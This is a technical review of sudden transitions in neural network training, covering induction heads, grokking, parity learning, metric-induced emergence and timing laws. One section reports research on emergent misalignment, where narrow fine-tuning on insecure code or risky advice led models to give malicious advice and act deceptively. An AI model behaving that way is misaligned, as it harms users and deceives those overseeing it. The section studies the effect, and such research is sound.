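With d weights and positive curvature in every direction, the coefficient is d/2. It is lower when the loss surface is *degenerate*, meaning the weights can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. Sharpness, by contrast, measures only the steepest direction. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the sharpness 100 times as large but leaves the coefficient unchanged.

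Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a language model. Researchers instead start at the current weights, add random noise to the training steps and pull the weights back if they stray too far. The estimate is

k ≈ nβ × (average loss during the noisy steps − loss at w*)

where n is the number of examples and β sets the noise level, with a larger β meaning less noise. During training the weights are rarely at an exact minimum, and the estimate depends on the noise settings, so its changes within a run are more informative than its absolute value.

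#### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimated coefficient to divide the training of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters into five stages. The model trained for about 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. The first stage ends at step 900, the third at step 9,000 and the fourth at step 17,500. The induction circuit forms during the third and fourth stages.

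The fourth stage alone takes 8,500 steps, or 17 percent of the run. A stage boundary therefore marks a change in the kind of development, and it doesn't imply that the weights change suddenly there.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same model in more detail. They used the same kind of noisy exploration around the current weights, but measured a *susceptibility* for each pair of attention head and token in context. Suppose the noise changes only one head. If changes that raise the overall loss raise the loss on a particular token even more, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict that token. If those changes tend to make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably lowers that token's probability.

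The model has 16 heads, so each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar susceptibilities close together. At step 900, different kinds of token were barely separated. The susceptibilities changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, and tokens that completed a repeated pattern moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. Spaces and line breaks also formed their own group, which Wang and colleagues link to a previously unknown mechanism for counting them.

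These patterns make up a small part of the total variation. A single direction, in which all heads tend to help or hinder a token together, accounted for 98.8 percent of the variance at step 900 and still accounted for 95.2 percent at the end. The overall development was similar in four runs with different starting weights and data order, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a particular choice of either. The two-dimensional plots show only four checkpoints, so they are better evidence for the order of the changes than for their speed.

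### Fine-tuning on harmful data

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can also change behaviour suddenly. One example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers first reported it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), those models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, while models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not.

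#### A weight vector that turns

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with a very small *adapter*, a set of new weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The smallest kind of adapter adds the product of two vectors, A and B, to one weight matrix. A determines which inputs activate the adapter, and B determines what the adapter adds to the layer's output. Turner and colleagues reported that the adapter's vector rotated within a short window of training, as broad misalignment appeared.

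Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. They saved the adapter every five steps and used a measure of rotation from Turner and colleagues. If v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

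v(t + 5) − v(t)  and  v(t − 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses. It can also be near 0 without a turn, because successive movements in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles when random noise dominates the updates. Rao and colleagues therefore left out steps where the vector had hardly moved.

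The researchers measured misalignment by asking the model eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each, and having another language model score them. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Broad misalignment appeared, and the cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases, the cosine had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues conclude that the rotation is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

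This weakens the 2025 result without fully refuting it. Rao and colleagues scored answers only at every 25th checkpoint, so they tracked behaviour much less closely than weights. They also compared the small adapter's spike at step 200 with misalignment scores from a larger adapter, although they report the same general pattern for both. The safest reading is that a sharp turn in the weights can accompany misalignment but doesn't have to.

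#### How the data affect the switch

Rao and colleagues also found that misalignment seemed to disappear after only 40 examples of safe advice, and that later risky advice did not bring it back. Much of this was due to length, because the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, risky advice could make the model misaligned again. An abrupt change in behaviour can therefore depend on a superficial property of the training data.

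Researchers have also studied why fine-tuning produces broad misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* describes a 2026 result in which models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on a shared direction for general misalignment. The researchers argued that this broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one confined to the training task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards other solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Both results are consistent with training favouring the broad solution, but neither explains how suddenly a model reaches it.

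### How little is public about the largest models

The largest model in these studies of training from scratch has 13 billion parameters, and Olsson and colleagues (2022) analysed 14 checkpoints of it. The clamping experiments and the work on training stages used two-layer transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, still uses induction heads as its case study of phase transitions.

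The companies that train the strongest models generally don't publish checkpoints from partway through training, even when they release the final weights. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether induction heads form in the same window in these models, or whether other abilities also improve suddenly. They can run these checks on open families such as Pythia and OLMo, which include intermediate checkpoints, but those models are smaller.

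## When the test score jumps but the weights move gradually

Outside researchers know the largest models mainly through their test scores. A score can jump even if the weights, and the probability the model assigns to each correct token, change at a steady rate.

### All-or-nothing metrics

Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only an exact match counts, the expected score is p²⁰. Let p rise in a straight line from 0.5 to 1 over 50,000 training steps:

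| Step | p | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 20,000 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 30,000 | 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 40,000 | 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 45,000 | 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 49,000 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at a constant rate, but the exact-match score gains 88 of its 100 points in the last fifth of the run. A small test exaggerates the jump. At p = 0.7, the model has a 92 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

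Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this argument against claims that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. They plot against model size rather than training time, but the arithmetic is the same. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers seemed to rise suddenly as the models got larger, but the number of edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the abilities that others had labelled emergent were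 measured by exact match or multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading has a hard threshold, so with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real jumps are impossible, only that the metric created some of the reported ones.

### Transitions that remain under continuous metrics

A metric can change smoothly because it doesn't measure the ability in question. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this objection to edit distance. On a word-unscrambling task, edit distance correlated poorly with exact matches and levelled off in larger models.

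*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which it still finds jumps, including modular arithmetic. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, they would fall below the formula's threshold for a jump.

Du, Zeng and colleagues tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of exam questions, accuracy stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, also began to improve only after the loss fell below a threshold.

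A second continuous measure, the Brier score, improved even before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. With four options, a model fully confident in a random one scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The Brier score can therefore halve without the model learning any answers, so its early improvement doesn't rule out a threshold. But the accuracy that Du and colleagues measured rose gradually once it was above chance, so their curves show a bend, which is weaker evidence of a threshold than a jump would be.

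*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models trained from different random seeds, scoring each by its highest loss on any single token. The scores still fell into separate clusters, so a hard threshold in the metric can't be the whole explanation. However, this comparison between runs doesn't show how fast any one network changed.

### Learning parity

Even the loss, which is continuous, can stay flat while the weights move toward a solution. The clearest example is *parity*, the task of telling whether the number of −1s among k particular bits is even or odd. When k = 2, this is the XOR function. The network receives n random bits, each 1 or −1, and has to learn which k of them determine the answer.

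Knowing only some of the right bits doesn't improve accuracy on this task. The parity of any wrong set of bits, even one with k − 1 of the right ones, matches the correct answer exactly half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of small network on parities with n up to 30 and k up to 4. Each kind learned every task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs, given a suitable learning rate. In almost all of them, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped.

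The networks did not find the solution by random search. A random search would be most likely to succeed at the very start, but in a million runs none finished much earlier than the median. The time to reach the solution also depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which random examples the network saw. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight from its starting value kept growing.

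#### How the time grows with the number of bits

Barak and colleagues calculated the average gradient for one ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient is slightly larger for relevant bits than for irrelevant ones, by an amount proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2). Noise from random examples hides this difference until training has averaged over about n^(k−1) examples. Doubling n multiplies that number by 4 for k = 3 and by 8 for k = 4.

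In the experiments, training time likewise grew as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k and was larger for larger n. Any method that relies on noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs at least on the order of n^k such averages.

#### The weights can accelerate too

The steady growth of the weights does not mean that they move at constant speed. Barak and colleagues also analyse a simplified network that divides the bits into k groups, each with one relevant bit. It computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. All weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the product of target and prediction. Under gradient flow on the average loss, the irrelevant weights never move, and each relevant weight follows

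dw/dt = w^(k−1)

because its gradient is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t). With 10,000 bits in each group, this gives the following course:

| Time | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.1% |

By time 0.9, the relevant weight has grown from 1 to 10, but the error has hardly moved because the 9,999 irrelevant bits in each group still drown out the relevant one. The weight gains more than 300 after that, so it also jumps at the end of the plateau.

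### Grokking on modular addition

Barak and colleagues also trained parity networks on a small, reused set of examples with weight decay, and some fitted their training data long before they could handle new inputs. This delay is called grokking, and its best-studied case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Every training step used the same 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got nearly all of these right, but took about 10,000 steps to reach high accuracy on the other pairs.

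#### The learned circuit

The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For inputs a and b, its logit for a candidate answer c is approximately a sum of terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If c is the correct answer, every cosine is 1. If c is off by one, the five cosines add up to about −2 instead of 5. These five *key frequencies* carry the ability. Removing any of them from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it.

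#### Two progress measures and three phases

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to look back over training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the circuit becomes useful. *Excluded loss* is the training loss without the key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit. The two measures divide training into three phases:

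| Phase | Steps | Loss on new pairs | Internal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls with training loss |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, memorised answers disappear |

The circuit therefore forms over 8,000 steps without showing up in either the training loss or the test loss. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind grokking develops gradually. But in their measurements, the sum of squared weights, which reflects the overall size of the weights, fell smoothly while the circuit formed and then sharply during cleanup, at about the time the test score jumped.

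#### Weight decay

Once the network has fitted the training pairs, the output error is tiny and so is the gradient of the loss, but weight decay continues at full strength. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, it shrinks every weight by 0.1 percent per step, enough to halve a weight in about 700 steps if the gradient did not restore it. The circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorised answers need, so weight decay gradually favours it.

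Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and did not occur without any regularisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes three stages for two-layer networks, with weight decay removing the frequencies that the final solution doesn't use. Weight decay isn't always necessary, though. The networks of Prieto and colleagues generalised without it once rounding no longer stopped their training.

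#### From fixed features to learned ones

Another account attributes the delay to slow change in the network's features, the input patterns that its hidden units respond to. Training starts in the lazy regime, where the features hardly change and the network fits the data by recombining them. This can be enough for the training examples but not for new ones. Training on the remaining error then slowly changes the features, and the test score rises once they suit the task.

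In this account, small weight changes lower the training loss early on, and much larger changes later barely affect it. Weight decay can speed up the shift, because networks with smaller weights are less lazy, but the shift can happen without it. As Zhao points out, theorems about the lazy regime can explain how wide networks fit their data without explaining how they learn features.

Parity shows why fixed features may fail on new inputs. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, and Barak and colleagues prove that a fixed set of features can't work for all of them unless the set is comparably large or the weights on its features are very large. For modular addition, the two accounts are compatible, because the features are changing as the circuit slowly forms.

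### The geometry of gradients during grokking

Several papers from 2026 look for a sign of grokking in the gradients rather than in a known circuit.

#### Gradient cascades

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) borrows a method from earthquake models. The method places the gradient's N entries on a random graph unrelated to the network's wiring. Entries in the top 10 percent by size pass 30 percent of their value to their neighbours, which may push some neighbours over the threshold too. The size of the cascade is the total number of transfers. Across networks of different sizes, the largest cascade grows roughly as N^D, and for independent random numbers, D is close to 1.

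The first experiment used XOR, with eight network sizes from 81 to 2,001 parameters. D rose from 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to 1.20 after it, so a tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the size of the largest cascade by about 8 before the jump and 16 after it. The networks trained on all four possible XOR inputs, so there was no delay between fitting the data and generalising, and this was not grokking in the usual sense.

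Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, repeated the measurement on addition modulo 59, using transformers of six widths and holding back a fifth of the pairs for testing. This time D fell, from 1.12 to 0.92. The XOR paper calls this study's signature "identical", but D moved in the opposite direction. Wang interprets D = 1 as a boundary that networks cross from either side when they generalise. In runs that never generalised, D stayed above 1.

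Two tasks with opposite results are weak evidence for a general boundary. D also depends on how it is measured. In the XOR experiment, the cascades altered the gradients that updated the weights. When Wang ran the cascades on copies instead, D on modular addition differed by up to 0.14, which is less than the change from 1.12 to 0.92 but more than either value's distance from 1. The crossing on modular addition also appears only when the runs are aligned in time by their jumps.

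*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang and Du, 2026) applied the method to two families of language models, using gradients for four sizes of Pico-LM and weight changes between checkpoints for five sizes of Pythia. After the first steps, D stayed close to 1 in both families, without a sharp crossing.

D describes how large gradient entries combine on an artificial graph, but it doesn't measure how far or how fast the weights move. The XOR paper includes one direct observation of the weights. The inequality in their sizes rose by about 25 percent for about 50 passes through the data, then fell back. Across 1,000 random seeds, the peak came within 10 passes of the jump in accuracy. This is good evidence that the weights briefly reorganised, though only in a network that learns four examples.

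#### The path of the attention weights

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) studies the weights themselves. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with and without weight decay and with three random seeds, for a total of 36 conditions. With weight decay, the networks grokked four of the operations.

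Xu recorded the attention matrices every 100 steps and looked for the directions in which they had moved most. In the runs that grokked, a single direction accounted for 68 to 83 percent of the variance along each matrix's path. Even a random walk in many dimensions has about 61 percent of its variance in one direction, so these values are less striking than they sound, but they were still well above Xu's random-walk baseline.

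This result describes only the shape of the path, because weights can move along one direction slowly, quickly or both in turn. The singular values of the query matrix are more informative about timing. In one run on addition, the two largest were almost equal at step 1,700, one clearly dominated by step 2,800, and accuracy on new pairs jumped at about step 3,100. The change in the matrix took more than a third of the training steps before the jump.

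Xu also tested whether the directions that account for most of the movement are enough for learning. From step 500 on, Xu weakened every part of the gradient outside 16 of these directions. Weakening those parts by 75 percent delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing them entirely prevented grokking in all 12 runs, so the 16 directions were not enough on their own.

As a control, Xu repeated this with 16 random directions. Partial weakening then had almost no effect, which Xu takes as evidence that the learned directions are special. But the optimiser, Adam, may explain much of this result. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so weakening everything outside them scales down nearly the whole gradient evenly, and Adam's rescaling cancels the reduction.

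The same paper measures curvature by training on two batches in both orders and comparing the resulting weights. Where there is no curvature, the order makes no difference. This measure rose at least 500-fold in runs that grokked and at most 47-fold for the two operations that did not. It started to rise before the test score did, and *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern on two non-arithmetic tasks. But pushing the weights along the directions this measure identifies did not make grokking happen sooner.

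### How to test whether the weights jumped

Four checks can separate a jump in the score from a jump in the weights.

1. **Score the same outputs with a continuous metric.** The probability of the correct answer is a good choice. It should track the ability of interest, which edit distance failed to do for unscrambled words. The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a low score from zero.

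2. **Save checkpoints close together.** Several should fall within the jump. If they don't, training can restart from the last checkpoint before it, with the same data order and more frequent saving.

3. **Measure the speed of the weights.** This is the distance between neighbouring checkpoints divided by the number of steps between them. Random batches keep the weights moving even on a plateau, so the comparison should be with the typical speed during the plateau, at the same checkpoint spacing and learning rate. It should also cover separate layers or heads. If 1 percent of equally fast weights speed up tenfold, the speed of the whole network rises by only 41 percent.

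4. **Choose a progress measure without seeing the outcome.** Restricted and excluded loss fail this check, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. They also measured how unevenly the weights are spread over all frequencies, which requires no such knowledge, but this measure rose sharply only during cleanup. Nor does one measure suit every task. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a similar measure of sparsity tracked grokking well on modular addition, while multiplication needed a different one. A fair procedure is to choose the measure on one set of runs and apply it unchanged to new ones.

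The first three checks can come out in four ways:

| Continuous score | Speed of the weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Steady | The all-or-nothing metric created the jump |
| Jumps | Steady | Gradual progress crossed a point where it began to affect the output |
| Jumps | Peaks at the same time | The weights jumped too |
| Smooth | Peaks | The weights changed in a way this score doesn't register |

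## Predicting a transition before training begins

Researchers can calculate the length of the plateau in the product model or the sparse-attention model before training begins, because the equations are simple. Nobody has derived a comparable formula for a full language model, but researchers have fitted a formula to measurements of induction heads.

### A timing law for induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared language models trained with different batch sizes and context lengths. If each batch contains B sequences of C tokens, induction heads start to form after about

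number of updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where an update is one training step and e^13.26 is about 574,000. Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each update gives the number of tokens, which grows like B^0.63 × C^0.38.

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the law gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For B = 512 and the same context length, it gives about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. The larger batch therefore needs fewer than a third as many updates but almost nine times as many tokens.

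This happens because a larger batch makes each update better, but not in proportion to its size. The gradient is an average over the batch, and averaging over more examples removes more of the random noise. If doubling the batch made each update twice as useful, the number of tokens would stay the same. In the fitted law, doubling the batch reduces the number of updates by only 23 percent, so the number of tokens rises by 55 percent. Once little noise is left, a larger batch hardly improves the update. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this is why the number of updates changed little for batch sizes above 128.

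#### Locating the emergence point

To detect induction heads, the researchers gave each checkpoint 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. They tracked this attention for the best head over training and fitted three connected straight lines to it, one each for the flat start, the rise and the levelling off. The emergence point is the first bend, where the rise begins, so the law predicts when the heads begin to form.

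When Aoyama and colleagues instead measured the transition by the model's accuracy at completing the repeated sequence, they got different fitted constants. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the law then gives about 9,200 updates rather than 2,800.

#### How well the law fits

The fit covers 35 models. The researchers trained 29 of them, with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, on web text. The other six are Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, which is high partly because both numbers contain the factor B × C, and that factor varies about 4,000-fold between the models. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation, depending on which models were left out.

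Aoyama and colleagues also trained six of the settings with three random seeds each. The table compares the law with the averages of these runs, reading the paper's logarithms as base 10:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates by the law | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
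| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The law predicts the right order of magnitude everywhere, but the observed times level off at large context lengths and batch sizes. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should cut the number of updates before the transition by 35 percent, but the observed cut was about 11 percent. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cut the number by about 16 percent instead of the predicted 40 percent. The law may therefore predict transitions too early when both settings are large.

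Pythia's training runs follow this pattern. They used a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, for which the law predicts a transition at 0.82 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examined five of these runs and found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction heads at the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. The prediction is at least 23 percent too early, even though the data used to fit the law included Pythia models.

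#### Model size, learning rate and chance

The law leaves out model size because adding it made no significant difference. However, the effect of size is considerably uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for a model ten times as large runs from forming induction heads 26 percent earlier to forming them 33 percent later. Also, every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model, with the same batch size, context length and widely spaced checkpoints.

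Baherwani and colleagues did find an effect of model size in Pythia. They recorded when models with 14 to 410 million parameters first correctly answered a prompt that required repeating an earlier pattern, and larger models did so sooner on average. The two results are compatible, since a head can begin to form well before the model's top prediction is correct.

The law also omits the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same for all the models they trained. But Howe found that halving it in small transformers made the interval between the previous-token head and the induction ability 2.3 times as long.

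Even with identical settings, the random seed changes when a transition happens. In 30 runs that differed only in the seed, Howe saw induction appear after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. A formula based on settings predicts the same step for all 30 runs, so even a prediction at the midpoint of this range would be off by about 13 percent for the earliest and latest runs.

### The data needed for induction heads

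Batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, provided that copying from earlier text helps predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues use two numbers to describe how much copying helps. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. *Reliability* is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

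The researchers generated artificial text with 60 combinations of the two numbers and trained a two-layer model on each. They then fitted a boundary between the combinations that produced strong induction heads and those that did not:

reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378

If half the tokens are repeats, the reliability has to be at least 0.20 for the heads to form. If a tenth are repeats, it has to be at least 0.37, and if only a hundredth are, at least 0.89. Reliability matters more than frequency. The heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense for a copying mechanism, because copying is usually wrong when the reliability is 0.1, no matter how many tokens are repeats.

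Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. For example, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only if a few words were much more common than the rest, as in natural language, and words also fell into categories whose members had similar neighbours.

The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. In the web text used for the timing law, contexts of 64 tokens have a frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. Heads formed even though the formula requires a reliability of 0.30 at that frequency, possibly because the artificial text spreads repetition evenly, while natural text concentrates it in names and phrases that are worth copying.

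Aoyama and colleagues also varied the share of natural text passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition led to a steeper rise and stronger heads, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. No heads formed when only 30 percent of passages contained a repeated pair.

A forecast based on average properties of the text would fail if a few unusual batches triggered the transition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives evidence against such a trigger. The examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the examples during the transition.

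### What is fitted and what follows from a mechanism

The timing law and the data boundary are both regression fits. Noise in the gradient explains why a larger batch should reduce the number of updates, but no theory gives the power of 0.37, and the constant e^13.26 has no independent meaning. Both values could change with another optimiser, tokenizer or learning rate.

Context length shows why this matters. In the sparse-attention model, a longer context lengthens the plateau, but in the fitted law it reduces the number of updates before the transition. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context puts more tokens into each update and more repeated pairs into each sequence, but also makes the right token harder to find. They think the first two effects dominate in their data and that the third may take over in very long contexts. If it does, the law would predict fewer updates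 where more are needed.

### Targets with one unknown direction

For some artificial tasks, researchers have proved how training time grows with the number of inputs. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies a target of the form f(v·x), where x is a list of N independent standard normal inputs, v is an unknown vector of length 1, and f is a known function. A single unit computes f(w·x), and training has to turn its weight vector w, also of length 1, until it matches v. Each training step uses one new example.

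The overlap m = w·v measures progress. It is 1 when the unit has found v, and its size is about 1/√N for a random start, or 0.018 for N = 3,000. The average loss depends only on m and can be written as a constant minus a sum of powers of m. Near m = 0 the lowest power dominates, and its exponent k is called the *information exponent*. The slope of m^k is proportional to m^(k−1), so without noise

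dm/dt ∝ m^(k−1)

A chain of k equal small weights follows the same equation, so a higher k again means a much longer plateau.

The function f determines k. If f(z) is correlated with z itself, for a standard normal z, then k = 1. This is true of z³, because the average of z × z³ is 3. For z³ − 3z the average is 3 − 3 = 0, and there is no correlation with z² either, so k = 3. A small change to the target can therefore change the training time enormously:

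| Target function f(z) | Information exponent k | Examples needed | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | N | 2 times as many |
| z² | 2 | N ln N | slightly more than 2 times |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | N² | 4 times |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | N³ | 8 times |

These entries leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so they predict how the wait scales and not how long it is.

Noise causes much of the increase. For k = 3, the equation without noise gives about N^1.5 examples at a fixed step size. But the gradient from a single example is very noisy, and the noise would overwhelm the tiny signal near m = 0. So the step size has to be smaller by a factor of about √N, which raises the total to N².

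Once m is no longer tiny, the unit needs only about N more examples, whatever k is. For k = 2 and above, the plateau therefore takes up almost the whole run when N is large. In simulations with N = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues saw this for both z² and z³ − 3z. The plateau's length also varied from run to run. Runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 instead all followed nearly the same path.

The theorem assumes that the initial overlap is positive. For an odd k such as 3, a negative overlap moves towards zero instead of growing, so the sign of the random initial overlap matters as well as its size.

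### Targets that can be learned in steps

A target with several parts can be much easier to learn than its hardest part alone. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1:

f₁ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

f₂ = z₁z₂z₃z₄

The network must learn which four of the d inputs matter. For f₂, the parity of four bits, it has to find all four together. For f₁, it can learn z₁ from the first term, which makes z₂ easier to learn from the second term, and so on up the "staircase".

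The *leap* measures this difference. It is the largest number of new inputs that any one term of the target adds when the terms are listed in the order that makes this number smallest. The leap is 1 for f₁ and 4 for f₂. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d steps if L is 1. With d = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100 steps for f₁ and a million for f₂.

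Adding an intermediate term to the target can greatly shorten training. A target that is the product of eight inputs has a leap of 8 and should take about d⁷ steps to learn. If the target also contains the product of the first four inputs, the leap falls to 4 and the time to about d³ steps, even though the network has more to learn. A partial solution helped in the same way in Reddy's induction task.

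The theory also predicts when plateaus occur during a run. In a simulation with d = 100, the target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each, and the times roughly matched d, d³, d³ and d⁴.

The general claim remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, a restricted class of targets and a modified training procedure that trains the layers separately. Their proof of step-by-step learning requires the leaps to get larger as training proceeds. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, a leap of 1 is necessary and almost always sufficient for learning from a number of examples proportional to d.

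Both results concern training in which each example appears only once. According to Abbe and colleagues, reusing examples should reduce the number needed. A greater obstacle to applying the theory to language models is that it requires knowing which terms the target contains. Those terms are easy to identify for a constructed task, but nobody has a list of them for next-token prediction.

### Loss thresholds

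Another approach uses the training loss to predict when a transition will happen, without modelling its mechanism. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. They found that accuracy on two sets of exam questions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, starts to rise when the loss falls to about 2.2. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they had reached it through greater size or longer training.

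Loss curves are fairly predictable, so developers could estimate from small runs when a planned model will reach the threshold loss of 2.2, and expect the ability to appear then. But the loss falls slowly late in training, so a small error in the threshold can change the predicted time a lot. If the loss falls by 0.1 each time the amount of training doubles, an error of 0.1 in the threshold changes the predicted time by a factor of two.

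The threshold also has to be known in advance, but Du and colleagues found theirs from models that had already crossed it. They conclude that extrapolating from models with a higher loss cannot predict every new ability. Their models all used the same data, tokenizer and architecture, and a loss of 2.2 means something different with another tokenizer because loss is averaged per token.

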